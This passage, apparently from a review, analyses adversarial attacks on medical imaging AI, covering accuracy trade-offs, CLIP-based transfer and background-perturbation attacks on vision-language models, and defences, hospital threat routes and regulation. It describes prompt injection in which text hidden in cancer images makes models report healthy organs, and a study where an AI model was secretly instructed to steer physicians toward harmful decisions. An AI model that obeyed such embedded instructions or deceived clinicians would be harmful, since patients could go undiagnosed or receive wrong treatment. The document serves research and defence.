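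Ordinary differences between scans are far larger than the radius of 0.58. Brightening the whole X-ray by 5% of the pixel range gives a 2-norm of 11.2, about 19 times that radius. A slight turn of the patient would probably exceed it too. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so a provably stable model can still be wrong.

Extending the radius would create a medical problem, because the guarantee would cover small lesions as well as adversarial perturbations. A faint spot of 10 by 10 pixels, 14 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, has a 2-norm of about 0.55. If the smoothed model classifies an X-ray as healthy with a radius of 0.58, it is guaranteed to give the same result after such a spot appears, even if the spot is an early tumour. Stronger noise gives a larger radius but also hides more of the fine detail that doctors look for. Smoothing also requires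 thousands of runs through the network for every diagnosis.

### Ten thousand people in a screening programme

How often attacks happen determines whether a loss of accuracy is worth accepting. In a hypothetical programme that screens 10,000 people, 1% have the disease. The ordinary model detects 95% of the sick and clears 90% of the healthy. Hardening lowers these figures to 90% and 88%.

| Result without any attack | Ordinary model | Hardened model | Difference |
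|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases among 100 sick people | 5 | 10 | 5 more |
| False alarms among 9,900 healthy people | 990 | 1,188 | 198 more |

Now suppose that an attacker hides the disease in some of the sick people's scans. Assume that the attack always fools the ordinary model and that the hardened model still detects 70% of the altered cases. If q is the share of sick people whose scans the attacker alters, the two models miss the same number when

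0.05 (1 − q) + q = 0.10 (1 − q) + 0.30 q

which gives q = 0.067. Hardening reduces missed cases only if the attacker alters the scans of more than one sick person in 15. Even if attacks had no effect at all on the hardened model, the figure would be one in 19. Neither calculation counts the 198 extra false alarms, each of which means worry, another scan or a biopsy for a healthy person.

The threshold is lower for attacks that make healthy people look sick. A hardened model that was immune to them would produce fewer false alarms overall than an unhardened one if the attacker altered more than about 220 of the 9,900 healthy scans. That is still a large number for a programme that takes its own images.

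Some hardened models lose less performance than this. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' ResNet lost 0.006 of AUROC on kidney cancer, but it was protected only against changes of less than a grey level. Rodriguez and colleagues' smallest X-ray network lost 3.4 points of accuracy, the best of twelve results that ranged up to a loss of 32 points. If hardening made a model immune and lowered its sensitivity by only half a point, from 95% to 94.5%, the model would detect as many cases as the unhardened one when the attacker altered one sick person's scan in 190. This is a good reason to measure the loss for each model instead of assuming it.

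Even weak protection may be worth having if it has almost no drawbacks. A hardened model may force the attacker to make a larger change, which a person or a detector might notice. The case for hardening is stronger for an insurer that accepts photographs from people who profit from a particular diagnosis than for a hospital that screens patients with its own scanner. But the insurer's attackers would concentrate on borderline images, where the hardened model is probably weakest.

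## Attacks on models that read images and write text, 2023 to 2026

Nearly all the models discussed so far choose from a fixed list of answers. Vision-language models answer in sentences, so they can draft a radiology report or explain a scan to a patient. Researchers began attacking general-purpose models of this kind in 2023, and by 2026 they had used medical images to attack some of the best-known commercial ones. These attacks change what the models write, but it is much harder to measure how often they succeed.

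### From pixels to sentences

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, describe a typical vision-language model as three networks in a row. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, its features. A projector converts the features into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then writes the answer, one word or piece of a word at a time. For an image I and a question T,

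answer = L(M(f(I)), T)

where f is the encoder, M the projector and L the language model.

Each new word depends on the image, the question and the words already written, so the probability of a whole report y is a product:

p(y₁ | I, T) × p(y₂ | I, T, y₁) × p(y₃ | I, T, y₁, y₂) × …

Changing one word in a model's report can alter everything after it. If the model writes "There is no" where it would have written "There is a", the rest of the report will probably describe a healthy organ.

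An attacker who has a model's weights can use the same gradient attacks that are used against classifiers. For example, *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) used FGSM and PGD on models that outline a body part named in a text prompt, and found them vulnerable.

Companies keep the weights of models such as GPT-5 secret, so an outsider needs a substitute. The image can influence the answer only through the encoder, which means that the attacker can ignore the language model and try to shift the features. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is well suited to this. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar features. Anyone can download it, measure how well an image matches any sentence and compute the gradient of that match for every pixel. In outline, the attacker's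 task is to

maximise cos(f(x + δ), g(s)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where g is the text encoder, s is a false description, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction.

The attack transfers only if the perturbation shifts the features of the target's own encoder and the shift survives the projector and the language model. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer on captions of everyday photographs at ε = 8/255, or eight grey levels, with one version of CLIP as the substitute. The attack succeeded more often against two open models that use the same type of CLIP encoder as the substitute (99.8% of images for OpenFlamingo and 55.4% for LLaVA) than against four models with other encoders (33% to 41%).

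They also compared which parts of an image matter most to each network. They took the most important fifth of the patches for each network and measured the overlap, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap between CLIP and LLaVA was 0.112, close to the roughly 0.111 expected for two fifths chosen at random, so the patches that matter most to CLIP are almost no help in predicting which matter most to LLaVA. The overlap rose to 0.223 when they used a caption to find the relevant patches, so their attack concentrates its changes on the things that a caption mentions.

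### A believable wrong report

An attacker who targets a classifier has only a few wrong answers to choose from, and any of them may be enough. When the model writes a report, the errors must also be believable. A doctor will notice the error if the model describes a liver cyst on a chest X-ray. A report that places a left-lung tumour in the right lung, or describes a severe narrowing of an artery as mild, is much more dangerous.

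An attack's success is hard to score when the model's output is text. "There is a mass" and "There is no mass" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while "The lungs are clear" and "No abnormality on either side" share no words but mean the same thing. Counting changed words therefore doesn't show whether the meaning changed, and having doctors read thousands of reports is expensive. Researchers usually ask another language model to grade the answers, so the results depend on that model's instructions and mistakes.

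### Perturbing the background

In April 2026, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues attacked six vision-language models in *When Background Matters*, using 1,000 public medical images that included X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound images and photographs of skin. Earlier attacks had left visible marks on grey medical images. Their attack changes only patches of the background, outside the area that matters for diagnosis.

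A language model first rewrites the findings, changing a few clinically important details. The attack then alters the image's background so that its features resemble those of a target expressing the false findings. Another term in the loss draws the network's attention away from the diseased area and towards the altered patches. Ghosh and colleagues computed the perturbations on four versions of CLIP, with ε = 16/255, and tested them on other models without using those models' weights.

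They compared the attack with five earlier ones, two of them from 2023. The table shows a combined score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the text is more misleading and the altered image is closer to the original.

| Target model | Best earlier attack | Background attack |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision (medical) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
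| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| MedVLM-R1 (medical) | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The background attack did best against every model, but not always by as much as the paper's text suggests. Ghosh and colleagues write that the attack's score against GPT-5 is nearly double the best earlier score, which they give as 0.225. But their table lists an earlier attack at 0.330, so the improvement is about a quarter.

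The paper defines its combined score as the geometric mean of the text score and the image similarity, but its main results use the simple product. For InternVL, the text score was 0.79 and the image similarity 0.85, which gives 0.67 as a product and 0.82 as a geometric mean. The choice doesn't affect which attack ranks highest.

### What the text score measures

Dividing the combined score by the image similarity of about 0.85 leaves a text score of about 0.48 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4 graded each attacked answer from 0 to 1, and its instructions describe 0.4 to 0.6 as a partial or ambiguous success. An average of 0.48 could come from a mixture of complete successes and complete failures, or from a thousand ambiguous changes, so it doesn't mean that the attack succeeded on 48% of images.

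GPT-4 also compared each attacked answer with the model's answer to the clean image, not with the patient's true findings. If the model was wrong at first and the perturbation corrected it, the grade could still be high. A fairer test would need a control, such as random noise of the same size, to show how much the answers change without a calculated attack. None of the five comparison attacks serves as such a control.

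The attack's separate parts did matter, since removing any of them lowered the text score:

| Version of the attack | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target built from the image only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Target built from the text only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| No shift of attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Full attack, ε = 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Full attack, ε = 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
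| Full attack, ε = 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.46 to 0.48 | 0.39 |

The fall without the attention term fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that background changes alone transfer poorly. Zhang and colleagues instead perturb the objects that a caption would mention. The other group perturbs only the background to avoid disturbing the anatomy, so it has to make the model attend to the background.

At ε = 4/255, the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1 are close to the 0.2 to 0.3 range that GPT-4 was told to give answers with no meaningful change in diagnosis. The headline results therefore depend on a fairly large perturbation of 16 grey levels, or about 0.063 on a 0 to 1 scale. That is about three times the 0.02 that Finlayson and colleagues used in 2018, if they used the same scale. Bortsova and colleagues could faintly see changes of about 2.5 grey levels on X-rays.

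### Whether clinicians could see the change

Ghosh and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible and say the attack is stealthy enough to deceive human experts. They had three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rate 30 altered images of each type for each of three attacks. On the image quality scale, 5 meant indistinguishable from the original and 3 meant noticeably changed but still readable.

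The interns rated the background attack 3.5 on average, closer to "noticeable" than to "indistinguishable". Two earlier attacks scored 3.1 and 1.5. The new attack is less visible than those, but the ratings contradict the claim that nobody can see it. They also don't show how many radiologists would notice the changes during ordinary work, without the original image for comparison.

The interns rated the harm done by the altered text at 3.94 out of 5, where 3 meant mildly misleading and 5 meant likely to cause a serious diagnostic error. Their ratings are better evidence than GPT-4's grades that the wrong answers matter medically. In one example, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour on an MRI scan described the altered scan as normal.

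The attack worked better on some types of image than others. Against BioMedLlama-Vision, the text score was 0.93 for MRI scans but only 0.29 for mammograms. Ghosh and colleagues expect the attack to work less well on microscope slides, where tissue often fills the picture and leaves little background to alter.

### One hundred chest X-rays and GPT-4.1

Zhang and colleagues ran one medical test of their attack, using 100 chest X-rays divided evenly among four categories: normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. They perturbed the images at an average budget of 8/255 per pixel and asked GPT-4.1 to choose a category and describe the findings. GPT-4.1 chose the wrong category for 61 of the 100 images.

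With so few images, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. A bigger problem is that the paper gives no error rate for GPT-4.1 on the unaltered X-rays. Random guessing among four equally common categories would be wrong 75% of the time, so an error rate of 61% is weak evidence that the attack worked unless the model made far fewer errors on the unaltered images.

This baseline varied widely in the paper's tests on everyday photographs. On questions about text in the photographs, Kimi-VL's error rate rose from 8.0% on clean images to 56.2% under attack. BLIP-2 was wrong 93.6% of the time under attack, but most of that error was there already, since it was wrong 88.8% of the time on clean images.

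The four X-ray categories also overlap. The instructions to GPT-4.1 defined lung opacity as any abnormal opacity, and COVID-19 as a particular pattern of opacities. In the published example, GPT-4.1 changed its answer from lung opacity to COVID-19, stated high confidence, and invented a description of the typical COVID-19 pattern. This error could still send a patient into unnecessary isolation, but it is less serious than missing the disease altogether.

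GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and Zhang and colleagues tested a newer model only on everyday photographs, using an attack that combined three versions of CLIP. The attack succeeded on 81.7% of captions from GPT-5.4, compared with 80.0% for the older GPT-4o and 66.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This suggests that keeping the encoder secret hasn't solved the problem, though the test didn't measure how GPT-5.4 would do on X-rays.

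### Instructions hidden in an image

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily vision-language models follow instructions written in an image. The researchers collected 18 images of confirmed cancers: CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the liver; photographs of melanoma; endoscopy images; and microscope slides. They then added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

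The instruction appeared in the question, in the image, or in another image sent just before it. Within images, the instruction was large and clear, faint, or tiny. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

| Model | No hidden instruction | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

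Unlike the GPT-4.1 test, this one includes error rates without an attack, and the increase is large for all four models. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed instructions in faint or tiny text about as often as those in large, clear text. Faint text worked less well on the Claude models, perhaps because they couldn't read it. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of cancers with faint text, fewer than with no instruction, which illustrates how uncertain figures from 18 images are.

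A gradient-based perturbation changes the features until the network no longer represents the image correctly. An attacker using a hidden instruction only has to write a sentence. The encoder may still represent the tumour correctly, but the language model follows the instruction and writes that the organ is healthy.

The two attacks therefore need different defences. Training a model on PGD examples teaches it to ignore small changes in pixel values, but does not teach it to ignore instructions printed on a scan. A person can read a hidden sentence by increasing the contrast and zooming in, whereas a perturbation looks like noise at any magnification. Software could also search images for text, but it would have to allow for the labels that many scans carry, such as the side of the body or the settings of the machine.

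All four models date from 2024. In July 2026, a team that again included Clusmann studied models that advise surgeons (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*).

### Errors on rare anatomy

Vision-language models also make serious mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected 100 images of unusual anatomy, such as two kidneys fused into one or a hand with six fingers, and 100 matching images of ordinary anatomy. They asked 25 models and three medical students the same simple questions about the images, such as how many kidneys were visible.

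| | Ordinary anatomy | Unusual anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% |
| Average of 25 models | 71% | 28% |

The models mostly gave the answer that would be right for a patient with typical anatomy. They counted two kidneys in 96% of cases where the patient had a single fused one. Larger models were hardly better. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on unusual anatomy was 25.0% for the version with 2 billion weights and 25.9% for the one with 235 billion. Longer reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Telling the models to expect rare anatomy usually raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points but lowered it by 6 for one model.

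About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, the most common form of fused kidney, so a hospital that scans the abdomens of 10,000 people a year would see about 20 such patients. Attackers would have to succeed on quite a few kidney scans there to cause more miscounts than horseshoe kidneys do. Miscounts caused by the anatomy also recur with every such patient, while an attacker has to alter each file.

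Counting kidneys is a different task from making a diagnosis, and Mayer and colleagues don't claim that the models would treat these patients worse. They also asked a few treatment questions, and three models did better on unusual anatomy than on ordinary anatomy. The models apparently tended to choose the cautious option regardless of the image, which happened to be correct for the patients with unusual anatomy.

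In a further experiment, the researchers wrongly suggested in the prompt that the anatomy was unusual, and the models began to fail on ordinary images instead. A mistaken sentence in the patient's notes might therefore mislead a model in much the same way as a malicious instruction hidden in the scan.

### Defences for models that write text

Clusmann and colleagues tested two defenses against hidden instructions, separately and together. They told the models to answer ethically, and they had a second copy of the model check the image and the first answer for malicious content. Nothing worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical prompt reduced the share of successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. A second copy of the same model is a weak safeguard because it can read and follow the same hidden instructions.

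Ghosh and colleagues tested random noise and ComDefend, a network that compresses and rebuilds the image, as defences against their attack. They describe the attack as robust to both because it still beat an earlier one. But the defences lowered its text score from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on the medical model, BioMedLlama-Vision, where a simple filter removed about half of the effect. An attacker who expected the filter could probably recover some of the lost effect, as attackers have done with similar filters on classifiers.

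Adversarial training gives stronger results. *SafeMed-R1* used Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights and about 89,000 pairs of medical images and questions, a fifth of which were kept for testing. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 95% on clean images to about 25% under PGD, while adversarial training kept it at 84.5% under PGD.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to reproduce correct answers and explanations from perturbed images. In the second, it writes several answers to each perturbed image, a separate network scores the reasoning in each, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. During this second stage, PGD searches for the perturbation that lowers those scores the most.

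The score in the second stage covers only the quality of the reasoning, not whether the final answer is right. A model trained this way could in principle learn to argue well for a wrong diagnosis. The high accuracy under attack suggests this didn't happen on a large scale. But that accuracy was measured against PGD, which was also the attack used in training, and an attack designed around the whole system might do more damage.

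*SafeMed-R1* reports that models trained to write out their reasoning resisted attack better than models trained only to follow instructions. Ghosh and colleagues also credit reasoning for the lower scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1. Their comparison is weaker evidence because those two models differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning.

Randomised smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of an image, and its guarantee rests on the most common answer. This is harder to apply to a model that writes reports, because it may word each one differently, leaving no most common answer even if all the reports agree. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a second model to sort the answers into categories or group those with the same meaning. The guarantee then applies to the category or group, provided the second model's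 error rate stays below a known limit. In radiology, such a guarantee might cover whether a report mentions a tumour, but not the location it gives, unless the answers were also grouped by location.

The guaranteed distance would also have to be much larger to cover the background attack. If the altered patches take up only a tenth of a 224 by 224 grey image and each of their pixels changes by 16/255, the 2-norm of the change is about 4.4. That is more than seven times the radius of 0.58 that smoothing with noise of 64 grey levels can guarantee when 99% of the copies agree.

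## Hospital conditions, known incidents and regulation, 2019 to 2026

In most of these experiments, researchers gave the altered image directly to the model. In a hospital, an attacker would first have to get the image past any checks and to the model, and the attack could still fail if someone questioned the result.

### From the scanner to the report

A scanner sends its images over the hospital's network to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). The archive, or a separate router, sends a copy to the AI software, which may run in the hospital or on a company's server. The software sends its result to the archive, the reporting system or the patient's record. A radiologist then reads the scan at a workstation and writes the report. People with different kinds of access could alter the image along the way.

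| Where the change happens | Who could make it | What could spoil the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| At the camera or scanner | The person taking the picture, or an intruder in the scanner's software | Every later conversion |
| On the way to the archive | Someone with a device on an unencrypted connection | Every later conversion |
| On a disc or upload from outside | The patient or another clinic | Conversion on import, then resizing for the model |
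| In the archive | An administrator, or an outsider with a stolen password | Resizing for the model |
| On the AI server, after resizing | A hospital or company employee, or an intruder | Nothing |

Mirsky and colleagues showed that the second route was open in the hospital they tested. Bortsova and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, give some reasons to expect that it is open elsewhere. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, was introduced before security was a concern and still has serious gaps. In 2020 the security company CybelAngel found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, all accessible without hacking tools. Access to these images doesn't necessarily let an attacker replace them, but he could train a substitute model on what he downloads. Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks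 transfer better when the substitute and target are trained on data from the same patients.

Attackers can also get into hospital systems through people. In Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), Reza Forghani, a neuroradiologist who oversees imaging informatics for an American hospital group, warns about stolen passwords and about the USB drives and discs on which patients bring in old scans.

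Resizing can ruin a perturbation or leave it intact, depending on how much the attacker knows. Suppose software shrinks an X-ray from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging each block of 10 by 10. If the attacker randomly raises or lowers each of the 100 pixels in a block by one grey level, the changes mostly cancel out, and the average typically moves by only 0.1 grey levels. An attacker who knows about the averaging can change all 100 pixels in the same direction, which moves the average by a full grey level. Some software instead keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 99, so the attacker needs to alter only that one.

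CT files store density in Hounsfield units, a scale of several thousand whole numbers, and software converts a chosen range of them, the window, to 256 grey levels. With a lung window 1,500 units wide, one grey level covers about six units, so a change of one unit usually disappears. With a brain window 80 units wide, one unit equals about three grey levels, so an attacker editing the file can't change a pixel by only one grey level, even if that would be enough to fool the model.

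Compression affects a perturbation only if it loses detail. Lossless compression returns the same pixels, whereas JPEG compression was among the changes that undid most of the iterated perturbations in Kurakin and colleagues' tests. An attacker who knows the hospital's settings can account for them when computing the perturbation. Otherwise, the attacker has to guess and may never learn whether the guess was right.

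The AI server is the most reliable place to insert a perturbation, because all the conversions have already happened and the radiologist's copy is unaffected. But an intruder who can change images there can probably change the result too. Replacing "pneumothorax" with "no finding" in an outgoing message requires no gradients and works every time. Perturbations make more sense for people who supply the image but can't access the software, such as a clinic that sends photographs to an insurer or a drug company that submits trial scans.

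### What else an attacker could do

Gilmer and colleagues made a similar objection to the whole field in 2018. They sorted attacks by what the attacker is free to do. Under the strictest rule, the attacker starts with an image he didn't choose and may change it only in ways that nobody could notice. At the other extreme, he may submit anything. They found no convincing example of a real product or service that an attacker would want to fool and where he would have to follow the strictest rule.

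Examples from outside medicine suggest that attackers often have better options than subtle perturbations. People who stream a boxing match illegally have to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but their viewers will tolerate a cropped picture. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. An intruder facing both a face-recognition camera and a guard would prefer a good mask to patterned glasses that fool only the camera. Similarly, an attacker who expects a radiologist to read the scan would do better to add a convincing fake tumour than noise.

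An attacker may not need to alter any inputs. He can submit ordinary ones and wait for the model to make a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Suppose a dermatologist photographs a harmless mole from five angles, and the insurer's classifier wrongly calls 10% of such photographs malignant. If the errors were independent, he would have a 41% chance of getting at least one "malignant" result. The real chance is lower because all five photographs show the same mole. If adversarial training raised the false alarm rate to 12%, the defence would make his fraud easier, and the 41% figure would rise to 47%.

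Robustness to small changes also didn't carry over to larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues took the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD, which nobody had yet broken within its perturbation budget, and tested it with two larger changes that left the digits easy to read. When they changed only the background around each digit, by as much as they liked, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a straight line at random across the image also caused misclassification, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the weights.

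Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed in the paper itself with the main text's claim that a classifier which makes more mistakes on ordinary images should be easier to attack. He answered that the number of mistakes matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and usable against several models. Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) examples make up a vanishingly small share of all possible images, yet anyone with the model's gradient can find one in a single step. He thought developers should decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness by estimating how often attackers will be present. By that test, one hardened ImageNet model beats an ordinary model only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

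The case for studying small perturbations is stronger for medical images than for road signs, because an insurer can check that a retinal photograph shows the right patient's eye. But in Gilmer and colleagues' terms, this check only requires the attacker to preserve the content. The attacker can still rotate the picture, blur it or change its contrast, as long as the eye remains recognisable. The check is therefore a reason to study manipulated medical images in general, but gives little reason to concentrate on changes of one or two grey levels.

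A drug trial comes closer to requiring an invisible change, because the hospital may still have the original scan when the company submits an altered copy. But an auditor with both files can subtract one from the other on a computer, which would reveal even a perturbation of one grey level. Invisibility helps only against someone who compares the scans by eye or sees only the altered one.

Bortsova and colleagues replied that adding or removing signs of disease was harder than adding noise, because generative networks need a lot of data, are difficult to train and may change the wrong structures. They expected attackers to prefer noise of limited size because it is sure to look realistic. This view was reasonable in 2020 but is less convincing now that a chatbot can produce an X-ray that many radiologists accept as real. However, changing a particular patient's scan convincingly is still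 harder than producing a new image.

### The incident record

No confirmed use of an adversarial perturbation against AI in clinical use seems to be publicly known. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on the absence of such cases from research papers and trade reports, not on a review of incident databases.

Even ordinary cyberattacks on radiology departments are poorly documented. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), told Healthcare in Europe that there are no published data on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. He also said that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, but that is hard to establish without data.

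Better figures exist for health care as a whole, but they mostly concern other crimes. According to the same article, the FBI recorded 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at American healthcare organisations in 2025. In the European Union, at least 289 security incidents affected healthcare providers in 2024, and ransomware caused an estimated 71% of those that disrupted patient care. Criminals who break into a hospital can immediately demand money for its files, while it is less obvious how they would profit from a wrong diagnosis.

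The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for ransomware, because ransomware comes with a ransom demand, while a successful perturbation looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. If a model reads 100,000 scans a year and gets 5% wrong, ten attacks would be hidden among 5,000 ordinary errors. To recognise an attack, somebody would have to suspect that particular scan and compare it with an untouched copy, which the hospital may not have. The hospital may also have little reason to look if the doctor corrected the result.

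### Whether a doctor would catch the error

Hospitals can answer that the software only advises and a doctor decides. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* builds on this idea by expecting the user of an imaging model to be a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the model and judge whether its output is valid. Such a practitioner could certainly notice that a model has labelled an obvious tumour as healthy, but only by looking at the image, forming an independent opinion and trusting it over the software's output.

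An experiment from October 2026 suggests that an AI model can mislead many doctors when it is instructed to. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries. All worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. They made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised real cases while talking to an AI model. Each physician used the same model under two secret instructions, one to steer them towards the correct options and the other to steer them towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed on both sets of options beforehand.

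| | Model steering towards correct options | Model steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 who made harmful decisions with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two participants suspected systematic manipulation. The abstract describes no condition in which participants worked without AI, so the gap of 47 percentage points includes both the benefit of the non-adversarial model and the harm from the adversarial one.

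The experiment tested conversation rather than altered images, so its result is a poor estimate of how often radiologists would follow a manipulated classifier. A hostile chatbot can choose its arguments, answer objections and lead up to a bad decision over several steps. A classifier fooled by a perturbation gives one wrong score without any argument for it, and the radiologist can check that score against the scan. The result is more relevant to vision-language models, which can write a fluent explanation for a wrong finding, although a perturbation doesn't give the model a plan to deceive anyone.

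A doctor's check also can't undo every effect of a wrong result. Some software sorts the radiologist's list so that urgent scans come first. If a perturbation makes that software classify a scan of a brain haemorrhage as normal, the radiologist may read the scan correctly but hours late.

The practice parameter suggests that hospitals track how often doctors override or change the software's results. A sudden rise might reveal an attack, but only if doctors are rejecting the altered results. If they accept them, the rate would stay the same or even fall.

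### Signing the image at capture

Cryptography can show whether a file has changed without anyone judging what the image shows. The scanner computes a hash, a short string of digits calculated from the entire file. Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256. An attacker who replaces the image could also replace the hash, so the scanner signs the hash with a secret key. The AI software later recomputes the hash and uses the matching public key to check that the signature belongs to it.

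A signature check would stop changes of any size made on the network or in the archive, including fake tumours, which adversarial training does not help against. Unlike the statistical detectors that Ma and colleagues tested, it also doesn't mistake an unusual patient for an attack.

A signature check raises an alarm even after legitimate changes. Resizing, lossy compression and a new CT window all alter the pixels, and removing the patient's name alters the file. The software therefore has to check the original before converting it, and the developer has to protect every later step. If a hospital removes names before sending scans to an outside company, the scanner needs to sign the pixels separately from the personal details.

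A signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since the device signed it. An intruder who controls a scanner's software can alter the image before the scanner signs it. A dermatologist can photograph an altered picture on a screen, put a patch on the lens, or photograph a different patient, and the camera will still produce a valid signature. An attacker who steals the secret key can sign any image. Signing therefore protects a hospital against outsiders in its network much better than it protects an insurer against the person taking the photograph.

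### What regulators and professional bodies require

None of the main American, European or professional texts sets a minimum score for medical models on adversarial examples. The texts differ in whether they are binding and whether they mention adversarial examples.

The binding US rule on medical device security is Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added to the act in December 2022 (Morgan Lewis, *From Vulnerability to Violation*, 2025). It applies to "cyber devices", roughly those with software that can connect to the internet. Manufacturers must have plans for handling vulnerabilities, processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and a list of its software components. The law does not specify what counts as reasonable assurance for a neural network.

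The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these duties in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a version from June 2025. The guidance recommends threat modelling, in which the manufacturer works out who might attack the device and how, along with security testing and controls such as authentication and cryptography. It isn't binding, and manufacturers may meet the law in another way. The incidents in its background section are ransomware attacks and flaws in common software components, not altered images.

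Another FDA document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), deals with models more directly. Its cybersecurity section lists model evasion, which includes adversarial perturbations, among the risks that manufacturers should address when they apply to sell a cyber device. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* gives the full list, which also includes data poisoning, model theft and a gradual loss of performance. The FDA document is still a draft marked "Not for implementation", more than a year after its publication in January 2025. The FDA has put the final version on its lower-priority B-list of planned guidance.

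Regulation of models that write reports is at an even earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by October 19. One idea in the paper is a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in the clinic. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper is neither guidance nor policy and sets no expectations for manufacturers.

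European law goes further, but its requirements don't apply yet. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples among the attacks against which developers must take measures "where appropriate". AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale normally counts as high-risk. The article gives no figure for robustness and leaves benchmarks to later work. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and to December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

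NIST's taxonomy gives developers and regulators common names for attacks and sorts attackers by their goals, knowledge and access. It is voluntary and sets no standard for how robust a model should be.

The American College of Radiology approved its practice parameter on imaging AI at its 2026 meeting, and *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) presents it as the first of its kind. Under the parameter, practices should keep an inventory of their models, test each model on local images against targets agreed in advance, and monitor performance afterwards. Its security clause is that practices should follow their own organisation's requirements. By its own description, the parameter is an educational tool and not a legal standard.

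A local test can show whether a model works on a hospital's own patients and scanners. It won't reveal a weakness to perturbations, because an undefended model can do very well on clean images and fail on every altered one. To find that weakness, the hospital would have to add an attack to the test, and it would probably need the model's weights or the manufacturer's help to do so.

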